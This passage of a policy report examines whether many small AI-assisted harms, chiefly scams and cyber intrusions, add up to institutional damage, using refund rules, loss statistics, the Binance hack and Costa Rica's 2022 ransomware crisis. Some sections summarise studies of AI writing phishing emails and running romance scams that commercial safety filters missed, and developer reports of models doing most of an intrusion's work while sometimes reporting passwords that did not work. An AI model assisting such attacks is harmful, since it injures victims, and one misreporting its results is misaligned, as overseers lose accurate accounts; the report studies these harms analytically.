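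Developers also know less than banks about small frauds. When a model drafts a polite request for payment, its developer cannot tell whether the debt is real, but a bank can see that the money is going to an account opened last week. A single-incident rule is easier to enforce, too, because a developer can usually find out whether its model contributed to a disaster but would have to guess at its share of half a million frauds.

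The reply depends on whether the other laws work. Other AI laws may not help much. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, describes most of the other state AI laws and proposals as concerned with matters such as bias and discrimination. Those rules mainly restrain businesses that use AI openly, since criminal gangs will not comply with requirements such as bias audits. Laws on scams themselves are a better test, and Britain and Australia have gone further with them than most countries.

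### Refunds in Britain

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. Victims should normally get back up to £85,000 per claim within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives the receiving firm a reason to close accounts that criminals control. A bank may deduct up to £100. It may also refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

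If the retired teacher who paid $2,000 for her grandson's bail had lived in Britain, she would probably have got nearly all of it back. She would not have needed to prove that a model had cloned his voice, or to know which model it was.

Most eligible victims have got their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reported that firms returned 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rule during its first nine months, or about £112 million. Those figures exclude losses the rule does not cover, such as transfers abroad.

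UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded losses of £257.5 million from this type of fraud in the first half of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. Losses might have risen faster without the rule, so the increase does not show that the rule failed. But a refund only moves the loss from the customer to the banks and does not take the money back from the fraudster.

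On the scale of absorbed, adapted and failed, the British payment system has adapted. Banks bear most of the direct cost, and honest customers face delays. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud may hold a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the normal limit. The refund rule does not require social media companies to share the cost, even when the scam began with an advertisement on their sites.

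### Prevention in Australia

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, spreads responsibility for dealing with scams across more industries. The government intended to start with banks, phone companies and digital platforms such as social media. Firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, report what they learn, and deal properly with victims. The most serious breaches can bring fines of more than A$50 million.

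The framework does not guarantee a refund. A victim complains to the firm and then, if necessary, to an external complaints body, and compensation depends on whether the firm met its obligations. Compared with the British rule, this exposes careful banks to less liability and careless platforms to more. Compensation is also slower and less certain for the victim, because a scam may involve a platform, a phone company and two banks, each of which can blame the others.

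The law's main duties apply to an industry only after the government has designated it, so the vote in February 2025 did not immediately change what firms had to do. Reported scam losses fell from about A$2.7 billion in 2023 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, before the vote, so the law cannot have caused that fall. The National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in July 2023 to share information among government, banks, phone companies and others, may have contributed.

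The Australian figures give the division-of-labour reply some support. Losses fell by about a quarter while AI tools were improving, and Australia had no equivalent of SB 53. One year's fall may not last, and the total leaves out unreported scams. But the fall does show that losses need not rise every year as models become more capable.

### Who is responsible for the total

Australia also comes closest to having someone responsible for the total. The National Anti-Scam Centre combines reports from several organisations and publishes a national figure each year. But its job is to count and coordinate, and no level of losses automatically requires the government to do more.

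Responsibility is more scattered in the United States. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 13 federal agencies were working against scams largely independently of one another. They had no government-wide strategy or estimate of the losses. The FBI publishes an annual count, but it includes only the losses that victims report to it.

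A division of labour can work with no one in charge if harms only add up, but it works less well if they interact or reach a threshold. Ten banks might each see a tolerable 10% rise in fraud and refund their customers promptly, while the police unit that investigates for all of them falls permanently behind. All the banks would have obeyed the law, and none would have had a duty to notice the backlog.

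New York could narrow the gap without a new statute. Its Department of Financial Services supervises banks, and from January 2027 it will receive AI developers' reports of critical safety incidents. From 2028 the department must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could ask the banks it supervises for their scam losses and publish the total in that report, beside the number of AI incidents. Legislators would then see both kinds of harm together, though not how much of the fraud was due to AI.

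## American scam losses in 2025

Nobody in the United States government is responsible for calculating Americans' total scam losses. Estimates by several organisations for 2025 range from $15.9 billion to $148.2 billion. Scams are probably the best measured of the small harms that people associate with AI, so estimates of the other harms deserve at least as much caution.

### Four totals for one year

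The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses came to $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Firms as well as individuals can file complaints, and almost $1.6 billion of the losses came from complainants in other countries. The total also includes crimes that are not scams, such as computer intrusions. The FBI classed $17.7 billion of the losses as fraud.

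The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, counts only the losses that consumers report. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, puts these at $15.9 billion, based on 3 million fraud reports. The FBI's complaint centre is one of nearly 180 organisations that pass reports to the FTC, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

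Both agencies' figures leave out victims who don't report the scam. The polling company Gallup, working with a coalition called the Stop Scams Alliance, instead asked a representative sample of 5,173 adults whether a scammer had deceived them. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), 6% said they had personally lost money this way in 2025. Gallup estimates that about 15 million people nationwide lost a total of about $68 billion. The estimate excludes businesses, children, and thefts in which nobody tricked the victim, such as most card fraud.

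*The Scam Economy* (2026), from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, gives the highest of the four totals. It multiplies the FBI's figure for losses by 7.1 to allow for unreported crime.

| Source | Total for 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | $15.9 billion | Fraud that consumers reported to the FTC or its partners |
| FBI | $20.9 billion | Internet crime that people and firms reported to the FBI |
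| Gallup | $68 billion | Scams on adults, whether or not they reported them |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148.2 billion | The FBI's total multiplied by 7.1 |

Gallup estimated national losses of about $68 billion by multiplying 5.8% of 267.2 million adults by $4,371, the average loss among people who were victims themselves. Gallup also reports a higher average loss of $5,578, which would give a total of $84 billion for 15.1 million victims. According to the methods section, that average covers every scam that respondents described, including scams on other members of their households.

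That total depends on only about 300 people, 5.8% of a sample of 5,173. Each respondent represents roughly 52,000 adults, so a single person who lost $100,000 adds about $5 billion to the national figure. Gallup gives a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The true total could also be higher because Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household.

The federation's multiplier has a different weakness. It comes from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had told law enforcement (1 divided by 0.14 is 7.1). Multiplying reported losses by 7.1 assumes that unreported losses are as large, on average, as reported ones. They are probably smaller, since Gallup found that victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about 3% of scams that cost less than $125, 11% of those that cost between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those that cost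 $2,000 or more.

Most of the money is in that top group, so a multiplier of about five would suit dollar losses better. Applying it to the FTC's total gives about $80 billion, fairly close to Gallup's estimate. This is only a rough check, since the FTC also receives reports by other routes. The FTC's own estimate of 2024 losses, adjusted for under-reporting, is up to $195.9 billion.

The FTC (2025) estimated that people aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, compared with the $2.4 billion they reported. The range is wide because nobody knows how often people with large losses don't report them. For losses by individuals, Gallup's $68 billion seems the most defensible single figure, as long as it is given with its interval.

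### How much of it is due to AI

The FBI tracked AI in its complaints for the first time in 2025. It found 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Gallup asked victims whether AI or a deepfake had played a part, and 12% said yes. That figure is a share of scams, not of money, and it reflects what roughly 57 respondents suspected.

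The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Gallup asked its respondents about AI, whereas a person filling in a complaint form may not think to mention it. Neither group could know for certain whether AI was involved. Someone who receives a fluent email from a stranger cannot tell whether a model wrote it, and a fraudster may use a model to translate messages or research targets without the victim ever seeing its output.

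The FBI believes that its count of AI-related losses is too low. Complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, and the FBI thinks this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because the figures would look the same if most investment scams had involved no AI.

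The count can also be too high. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it contains any reference to AI, and sometimes AI is only what the scammer claimed to be selling. The FTC has taken action against companies that misrepresented how much money customers could make with their AI products. A person who paid for a nonexistent AI trading robot would mention AI in a complaint, even if the scammer had used no AI. Some of the labelled complaints, including 763 about harassment or stalking, do not concern scams. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 labelled complaints.

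Even if every AI-assisted scam were labeled correctly, the labels would not show how much of the loss AI had added. If AI makes a scam 1.5 times as likely to work, two-thirds of the AI-assisted losses would have happened anyway, and AI caused about $300 million of the $893 million. If AI also lets a fraudster contact people he would never have had time to reach, all the losses from those extra contacts are due to AI. Complaints contain almost no information about which of these is happening.

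The average losses show how easily the data can mislead. Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the figure for all complaints. AI might therefore seem to make scams twice as lucrative. But investment scams, which are very costly with or without AI, make up 71% of the AI-linked losses. The difference looks much less consistent when complaints of the same type are compared:

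| Type of scam | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Fake business emails and payment requests | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Technical support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and appeals from "relatives" | $30,000 | $40,000 |

For technical support and romance scams, complaints that mention AI involve smaller losses than those that don't. The large gap for business email scams is based on only 135 complaints.

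The overall trend shows no clear effect of AI either. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, nearly all of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Over the next three years they grew by 21%, 33% and 26%. Growth might have slowed further without AI, and the pandemic and the spread of cryptocurrency complicate comparisons with the earlier years. Still, anyone who attributes the record total to AI has to explain why losses grew faster before AI tools became common.

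The FBI received 191,561 complaints in 2025 about phishing, in which fraudsters pose as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money. That was about 1% fewer than the year before and 36% fewer than in 2023. By contrast, Fraud.org's *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026) analysed 1,376 complaints and found that phishing's share of the total had risen by 85.6%. It named AI as one likely driver, and language models are certainly good at mass-producing messages.

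Scams that clone a relative's voice, like the one that fooled the retired teacher in the opening example, also cause smaller reported losses than their reputation suggests. Victims told the FBI they lost just over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025, less than 1% of the AI-linked losses. Embarrassment may keep many of these victims from reporting, but actual losses would have to be more than 100 times the reported figure to rival those from AI-linked investment scams.

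If AI accounted for about 4.5% of worldwide scam losses, its share would pass the expert panel's five-year threshold for a catastrophe. The FBI's figure is 4.3% and Gallup's is 12%, but neither covers the whole world or measures the losses AI caused.

### What experiments add

An experiment can isolate the effect of AI on at least one step of a scam. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent test phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked on a link. The rate was 54% for personalised emails from human experts, 54% for personalised emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, and 56% when a person checked and improved the AI's work.

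The groups had only about 25 people each, and clicking a link does not necessarily lead to losing money. Human experts achieved the same increase from 12% to 54%, so the increase was not simply the effect of AI. AI's advantage was that it needed no expert. Heiding and colleagues calculated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when fraudsters target large groups. If that is roughly right, AI matters more because it makes careful messages cheap enough to send to everybody than because it makes each message more convincing.

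In long conversations, however, AI may outperform human scammers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) studied scams that begin with an online friendship or romance and lead to a fake investment. Over a week of chatting, participants trusted an AI agent more than they trusted human operators, and 46% did what the agent asked, compared with 18% for the humans. The sample was again small and the request was harmless, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings.

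The same two studies also tested AI as a defence, with opposite results. In the email experiment, the best model recognised well over 90% of phishing messages with few false alarms. In the romance study, commercial safety filters caught none of the conversations. The difference makes sense because a phishing email contains its trick, whereas most of a romance scam is friendly talk that would be innocent between honest people. Defensive AI therefore looks most promising against cheap, high-volume scams and weakest against the slow ones that take the most money.

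### Most scams are small, but most of the money is not

In Gallup's survey, 56% of scams cost $500 or less, while the average was $5,578. Even if each of those smaller scams had cost the full $500, together they would account for only about 5% of the money lost.

In the FTC's 2024 reports from older adults, losses of more than $100,000 made up 5% of the loss reports and 68% of the money lost. The Pareto formula from the start of this report then gives a tail exponent of about 1.15, almost the same as for the "80/20 rule". At that value the variance is infinite, which helps explain why a survey of 5,173 people gives such a wide interval.

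The formula fits the FTC's counts only loosely. With an exponent of 1.15, there should be about 14 times as many losses above $10,000 as above $100,000, but the FTC counted only about five times as many. Reported losses are not a random sample of all losses, so the true distribution may differ from both.

Large losses also explain most of the growth. Between 2020 and 2024, reports from older adults of losses above $100,000 rose by 351%, while reports of losses below $10,000 rose by 39%. The hypothetical scenario of ten million equal frauds is realistic in scale, since America already has more victims than that and they lose more on average. But actual losses are so unequal that preventing half of the small scams would barely change the total. Much of the money goes to long-running investment frauds, many of them run by criminal organisations in Southeast Asia.

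Small scams hurt far more people than large ones. A woman in her 60s who lost $100 to a fake job offer told Gallup's interviewers that her household still depended on food pantries. Gallup cites a Federal Reserve estimate that 31% of adults could not cover an unexpected expense of more than $500 from their savings.

### Costs that no total includes

Among adults in affected households, 46% described the scam as a moderate or severe financial hardship, as did 58% of those in households with incomes below $80,000. 73% said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing, as did 65% of those who had only lived with the victim. These are people's own judgements soon after a bad experience, and Gallup did not follow them over time.

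Even among people who recovered all their money, 38% reported a moderate or severe hardship. One woman who lived from pay cheque to pay cheque got her money back after three days, but had to scramble for petrol and food in the meantime. In two-thirds of the scams, victims recovered nothing. British victims covered by the refund rule usually recover much more.

In 79% of cases, someone reported the scam to at least one organisation, usually a bank, but only 13% of scams reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. Of the victims who did not report, 75% thought reporting would not help them get their money back and 58% were unsure where to report. Their pessimism was reasonable, since only 30% of those who reported were satisfied with the outcome.

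Scams also take up the time of people who lose nothing. *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll of 1,133 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), found that 92% encountered suspected scams at least once a month. Gallup's figure for daily attempts was 41%, compared with AP-NORC's 58%. The questions differed, and AP-NORC's explicitly included online advertisements, which may account for some of the gap.

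Those percentages amount to between 110 million and 155 million adults who have to recognise a scam every day. If each spends ten seconds on it, together they lose between 110 million and 160 million hours a year. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $3 billion to $5 billion. The ten seconds is a guess, but the calculation suggests that the loss is real, though well below the amount stolen.

The evidence that people have changed how they live is weaker. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes adults screening calls and ignoring messages. Malek Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, draws on Gallup's 20 in-depth interviews to report that victims often become less willing to buy online or deal with unfamiliar businesses. One woman found the jewelry she wanted for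 her daughter's birthday on another website but was afraid to buy it. Another victim's son said his mother now waits for him to come home from school before she trusts a text message from a bank. Neither survey measured how common such habits are, or whether people who have never lost money share them.

### Whether the harms interact

American output was about $31 trillion in 2025, so $68 billion is roughly 0.2% of it, and the federation's $148 billion would be about 0.5%. A rich economy can bear losses of that size, especially since some of the money changes hands within the country. Any threat to institutions would therefore have to come from harms interacting with each other or crossing a threshold.

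One test proposed earlier was whether the harm per incident rises as incidents multiply. The average loss per complaint to the FBI rose from about $5,300 in 2020 to $20,699 in 2025. This could be a sign that scams interact, but a shift towards investment scams would produce the same rise even if no scam had made another more likely.

Individual cases are better evidence. Fraudsters often return to their victims and offer to recover the lost money for a fee. In March 2025, a fake email about a house purchase misled an older person in Missouri into sending over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account belonged to another scam victim, whom the fraudsters had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

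The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, suspicious because of the earlier case, alerted the sending bank, which recalled the payment. So although scams can make one another worse, detecting one can also prevent the next. The FBI's figures do not show which effect is larger.

### Adapted, with a gap in enforcement

American payments have adapted, on the scale of absorbed, adapted and failed. Payments still go through, and nothing in the four sources suggests that people are giving up electronic payment in large numbers. But this leaves honest users with worry and lost time, and victims bear most of the losses themselves.

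Some of the adaptation works well on a small scale. When victims report quickly, the FBI can ask banks to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, 58% of what the thieves had tried to take. In a separate operation, agents contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the calls saved them $226 million, and it referred 38 of them to specialists for suicide intervention. Together, the two programmes covered fewer than 8,000 cases in a year with a million complaints.

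Law enforcement is harder to evaluate. The FTC (2026) has brought a dozen cases under a 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and has obtained over $70 million for consumers. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025 alone. When someone loses $500, the police and federal agencies mostly do not investigate, recover the money or find the culprit. One victim said officers had told her there was little they could do.

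By the strict definition, that would be a failure at a core function. But accumulated harm could have caused it only if the police once handled small frauds adequately, and none of these figures shows that they did. A more cautious assessment is that enforcement has adapted for a few large cases and fails most victims of small ones, for reasons that probably predate AI. The government still had no single strategy for countering scams in March 2026, when federal auditors called for one in GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026).

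## Cybercrime: many small intrusions and a few very large thefts

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange, in just under four hours. That is equal to about 30% of the FBI's 2025 total for internet-crime losses, which came from a million complaints. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

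AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises Binance's first account of the attack. In June the hackers got into one engineer's computer. Binance noticed, replaced the machine and changed the passwords, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the team that manages its wallets (the software that stores and moves its cryptocurrency). In September they used a fake job interview to get into a second engineer's computer. In October they moved from there to two members of the wallet team, partly by misusing one of Binance's AI tools, and nine days later they began the theft.

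Binance also reported stopping 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If those were comparable attempts, its defences worked 98% of the time, and the one failure cost $6.3 billion. Until the last evening, the successful attack consisted of small break-ins of the kind security teams deal with every week. Cybercrime therefore does not divide neatly into the two kinds of scenario, because the same kind of break-in can lead to either small or enormous harm.

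Binance survived, and other companies froze part of the stolen money. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) put the net loss at roughly $3.8 billion, none of it passed on to customers. Withdrawals of the main currencies resumed within about two days. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reported that the exchange had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 3 November. On the scale of absorbed, adapted and failed, Binance adapted, because customers lost access to their money for a weekend and the company covered the rest from its reserves.

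### How much AI mattered

Nobody disputes that the hackers used Binance's own AI tool, but it is much less clear whether they brought any AI themselves. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's tool was the only novelty and that none of the other steps "required a model". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found no public evidence that AI tools were used in the break-in, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026).

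The most specific claim on the other side comes from Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder and largest shareholder. Zhao said the attackers used AI to analyse parts of the company's source code and did months of work in a day. He may well have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but the attackers' skill is also a more comfortable explanation than the company's carelessness. To his credit, he also said that years without serious trouble had made Binance's team complacent, as Tagliabue (2026) reports in *El fundador de Binance reconoció que la “complacencia” de los líderes*.

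Other people infer AI use from the attack's speed and precision. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) describes experts who suspect that AI helped with choosing targets and deceiving staff, though nobody has confirmed it. Speed alone is weak evidence. The tracing firm Elliptic followed the stolen money through about 40,000 transactions and 12,000 wallets. Its co-founder thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The same group had already stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, when AI models were much weaker.

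AI probably saved the hackers some time, but a state-backed group that could spend five months on one target might have succeeded without it. The theft is therefore poor evidence about the effects of mass access. Despite its size, it would probably not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, because people seem to have directed it.

### The rest of the stream

Most intrusions are far smaller. Zhao told the Oxford Union that cryptocurrency companies suffer three or four hacks a day (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). That is between 1,100 and 1,500 a year, and few make the news. *Game devs are being extorted with AI game-cloning threats* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes extortion attempts that are smaller still. Unknown people email small game developers and threaten to copy their unreleased games with AI unless they pay. They usually demand between a few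 hundred and a few thousand dollars.

Ransomware has the longest run of figures. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Gangs claimed about 50% more victims on their websites in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures are right, the average payment per claimed victim fell by almost 40%. Gangs exaggerate, so the fall may be smaller, but payments did not rise in proportion to attacks.

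Ransoms are also a small part of the damage. A cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, starting in September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events for insurers, estimated the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion. That is about three times Chainalysis's estimate of all ransomware payments worldwide that year.

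British government figures suggest that incidents are becoming more serious. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations respond to attacks, handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, almost the same number as the year before. But it rated 204 of them "nationally significant", up from 89, and the number rated "highly significant" rose from 12 to 18. This pattern fits better with attackers choosing more important targets than with small harms making each other worse. The NCSC decides which cases to take on, so its total may reflect its capacity as much as the number of attacks.

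AI developers also publish reports on the misuse they detect on their own services. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude against about 30 targets. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the work, but only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. OpenAI's 2025 reports mostly describe people using models to do familiar things faster.

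A newer case suggests this is changing quickly. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) cites a September 2026 Google report about an attacker who had got into a cloud service and used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

These reports show that criminals and spies use AI in real intrusions. But they are a poor basis for counting them, since each company sees only what happens on its own service and chooses which cases to publish.

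### How much the largest events hold

Researchers have fitted heavy-tailed distributions to cyber incidents for more than fifteen years, usually measuring size by the number of personal records exposed because firms seldom disclose their costs. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found a tail exponent of about 0.7. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) found that the tail grew heavier for breaches of more than 50,000 records, with the exponent falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

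All of these exponents are below 1, so the Pareto formula for the share held by the top few percent does not apply. For an exponent *a* in this range and a large number of events, the total is on average 1/(1 − *a*) times the largest event. With an exponent of 0.7, all the breaches together are on average only about 3.3 times as big as the largest one, however many there are.

A breach cannot expose more records than exist, and Wheatley and colleagues put that limit at about 200 million in 2015. With that limit and an exponent of 0.37, the largest 10% of these breaches expose about 85% of the records, and the largest 1% expose 27%.

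Dollars are less concentrated than records, because a breach with ten times as many records does not cost ten times as much. Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, found that 10% more records went with a cost about 3% higher, which means that cost grows roughly as the number of records to the power of 0.3. Dividing the exponent for records by 0.3 then gives an exponent for dollars, and the Pareto formula works again:

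| Exponent for records | Exponent for dollars | Share of costs from the costliest 1% | Share from the costliest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 7% | 40% |
| 0.37 | 1.23 | 42% | 74% |

The range is wide, and the true concentration is probably higher than either row implies because the conversion leaves out other reasons why costs differ. In Romanosky's data, the average breach cost almost $6 million, while the median cost about $170,000. Another analysis, by Jay Jacobs in 2014, found that costs grew as the number of records to the power of 0.76, which would put both exponents for dollars below 1.

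Some researchers doubt that the tail follows a power law. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found that a log-normal distribution described the sizes of American breaches well. A log-normal distribution also has a long tail, but it eventually thins out faster than a power law's. The researchers also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over the previous decade, so the apparent worsening may depend partly on the choice of model and data.

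The cryptocurrency thefts are at least as lopsided as any of these fits. By Chainalysis's count, suspected North Korean hackers stole more than $13 billion from 2021 through 2026, so the Binance theft alone makes up nearly half of that total.

If AI multiplied the number of intrusions by ten without changing the distribution of their costs, the typical cost of the largest would rise 2.7-fold using the table's first exponent for dollars, or 6.5-fold using the second. But the distribution may well change. If AI mainly helps unskilled criminals attack poorly defended targets, most of the extra intrusions will be small. The ransomware figures, which show more victims and less money, fit that pattern.

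### How small intrusions feed large ones

Some criminals specialise in breaking into organisations and sell the stolen logins to others, who carry out the ransomware attack. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these sellers in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware victims paid. It also found that payments to the sellers tended to rise about a month before ransom payments did. This is among the clearest evidence that small cybercrimes interact. One crime supplies the materials for the next, so a password theft that costs its victim nothing may lead to a loss of millions.

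The proceeds pay for more crime. A group that has just stolen $1 billion can afford to spend months on its next target. Greig quotes a LinkedIn post in which a former deputy director of the FBI says North Korea also uses stolen money to fund its weapons programme. Criminals may also learn from one another's successes. Roberts mentions reports that syndicates collect data about attacks such as the Binance hack to train models for cybercrime.

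Shared suppliers connect otherwise unrelated victims. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover affected more than 5,000 British organisations, many of which sold parts to the carmaker or depended on firms that did. Shared software spreads harm even more widely, and insurers worry about faults in it. On 21 October 2026 the security firm Wiz disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. According to Global Rift, attempts to exploit them rose from thousands to millions within hours, and four European governments took some of their websites offline as a precaution.

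### When the responders are full

The PHP flaws were disclosed in a month that the security industry calls "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 companies about it, mostly firms that help victims of break-ins, for a story that Claims Journal published as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported large increases in incidents. Among consultancies, Kroll reported 72% more than in October 2025 and Booz Allen Hamilton reported 27% more. The Israeli firm Sygnia saw attacks triple, and on 29 October alone it turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year.

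That is an example of a threshold effect. Suppose a firm can take 100 cases a month and usually gets 95, so it can help everyone who calls. If demand rises by 41%, the increase that the security company Rapid7 reported, the firm gets 134 requests and has to refuse 34 of them, about a quarter.

The rest of the survey is less alarming. Rapid7 said the number of severe incidents had stayed level, so the growth was in minor ones. Two other security companies, Sophos and Huntress, saw no increase, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. When some firms were full, others may have had spare capacity, and nobody has tracked what happened to the victims Sygnia turned away. The industry has adapted, though some victims have waited longer or gone without help. One bad month is not enough to show whether the industry can hire fast enough to keep up.

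Criminals ran short of staff as well. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, described an American company that tried to pay a ransom and was asked to "wait patiently" because the gang was too busy. A shortage of skilled labour has always limited both cybercrime and the defence against it. AI that could negotiate with victims would remove part of that limit for criminals.

### Costa Rica in 2022

The 2022 attack on Costa Rica is the best-known case of ransomware disrupting a whole government. It began in April, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so it is evidence about how fragile a state is, not about what AI adds.

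A Russian-speaking gang called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies, stole hundreds of gigabytes of data and demanded $10 million, then $20 million. The government refused to pay. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May 2022, his first day in office. He later said the attack had hit 27 institutions, nine of them badly.

The finance ministry switched off its computer systems for taxes and customs, and did not get them fully working again until June. Importers and exporters went back to paper forms, and goods piled up at ports and borders. Thousands of teachers received the wrong pay or none, because the education ministry's payroll depended on the same systems. On 31 May, a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals. Staff shut down the digital medical records and worked on paper,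 and patients missed more than 30,000 appointments in the first week or so.

Businesses lost about $30 million a day, according to early estimates. At that rate, two months of losses would have totaled $1.8 billion, or about 2.6% of the country's annual output. The true figure is probably lower, since traders found ways around the delays, but it would still be a far larger share of the economy than the 0.2% that Americans lose to scams in a year.

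The country recovered by rebuilding its systems and with foreign help. Spain, Israel, the United States and Microsoft sent assistance, and in 2023 the American government promised another $25 million to strengthen the country's defences. Conti stopped operating under that name within weeks of the emergency, partly because its internal messages had leaked, but many of its members moved to other gangs.

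The finance ministry *failed* at a core function for about two months because it could not run its tax and customs systems. The health service *adapted* for most patients but failed those who lost appointments they needed. The state as a whole adapted, since elections, courts and the police continued to work and a new government took office on schedule during the crisis.

It is harder to decide whether this counts as accumulation. One gang attacked most of the twenty-seven institutions in a single campaign, and much of the damage came from the loss of a few central systems. Without Hive's attack, Costa Rica would look like a single event of moderate size. That second attack makes the case a little more like the accumulative story, because it struck a government whose specialists were already busy with the first. But two large attacks are still very different from ten million small ones. The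 case shows that cybercrime can make an institution fail, but it gives little support to the claim that small intrusions can do so by adding up.

The case also suggests that countries can recover from such damage. A middle-income country of five million people lost its main tax and customs systems, refused to pay the ransom, and restored the systems in about two months. But it had rich allies with time to help. If ten countries had needed the same specialists in the same month, some would probably have waited much longer.

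### Defenders with the same tools

The latest AI models helped defenders at Wiz find the PHP flaws that caused so much trouble in October 2026. Global Rift notes that researchers reported the flaws privately, so nobody had to learn of them from a successful attack. If criminals alone had found the flaws, they could have exploited them in secret.

A competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested such tools earlier. For the final in August 2025, the organisers hid flaws in widely used open-source software, and automated systems from seven teams searched for them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the hidden flaws and repaired 43. The average cost was about $152 a task, which might be less than a human specialist charges for an hour's work. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

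Real-world repair is much slower. Anthropic identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and by the end of November 2026 it had confirmation that developers had fixed 629 of them, or 12%, according to a summary published with EconoTimes' *Zhao Urges Outbound Monitoring as AI Speeds Vulnerability Searches* (2026). Developers may have fixed others without confirmation. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who must check each report and make sure a repair does not break something else. When AI generates reports faster than they can handle them, a backlog builds up, as it does at the overloaded response firms.

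A fix also protects only those who install it. Publishing a fix helps attackers find the flaw, and after the PHP disclosure they needed only hours to exploit it. A large cloud company can update its machines in that time, while a town hall with one technician may take weeks. In a 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC predicted a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that do not. Better AI for both attackers and defenders could therefore leave the average organisation safer and the slowest ones much worse off.

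## Institutions flooded with machine-written submissions

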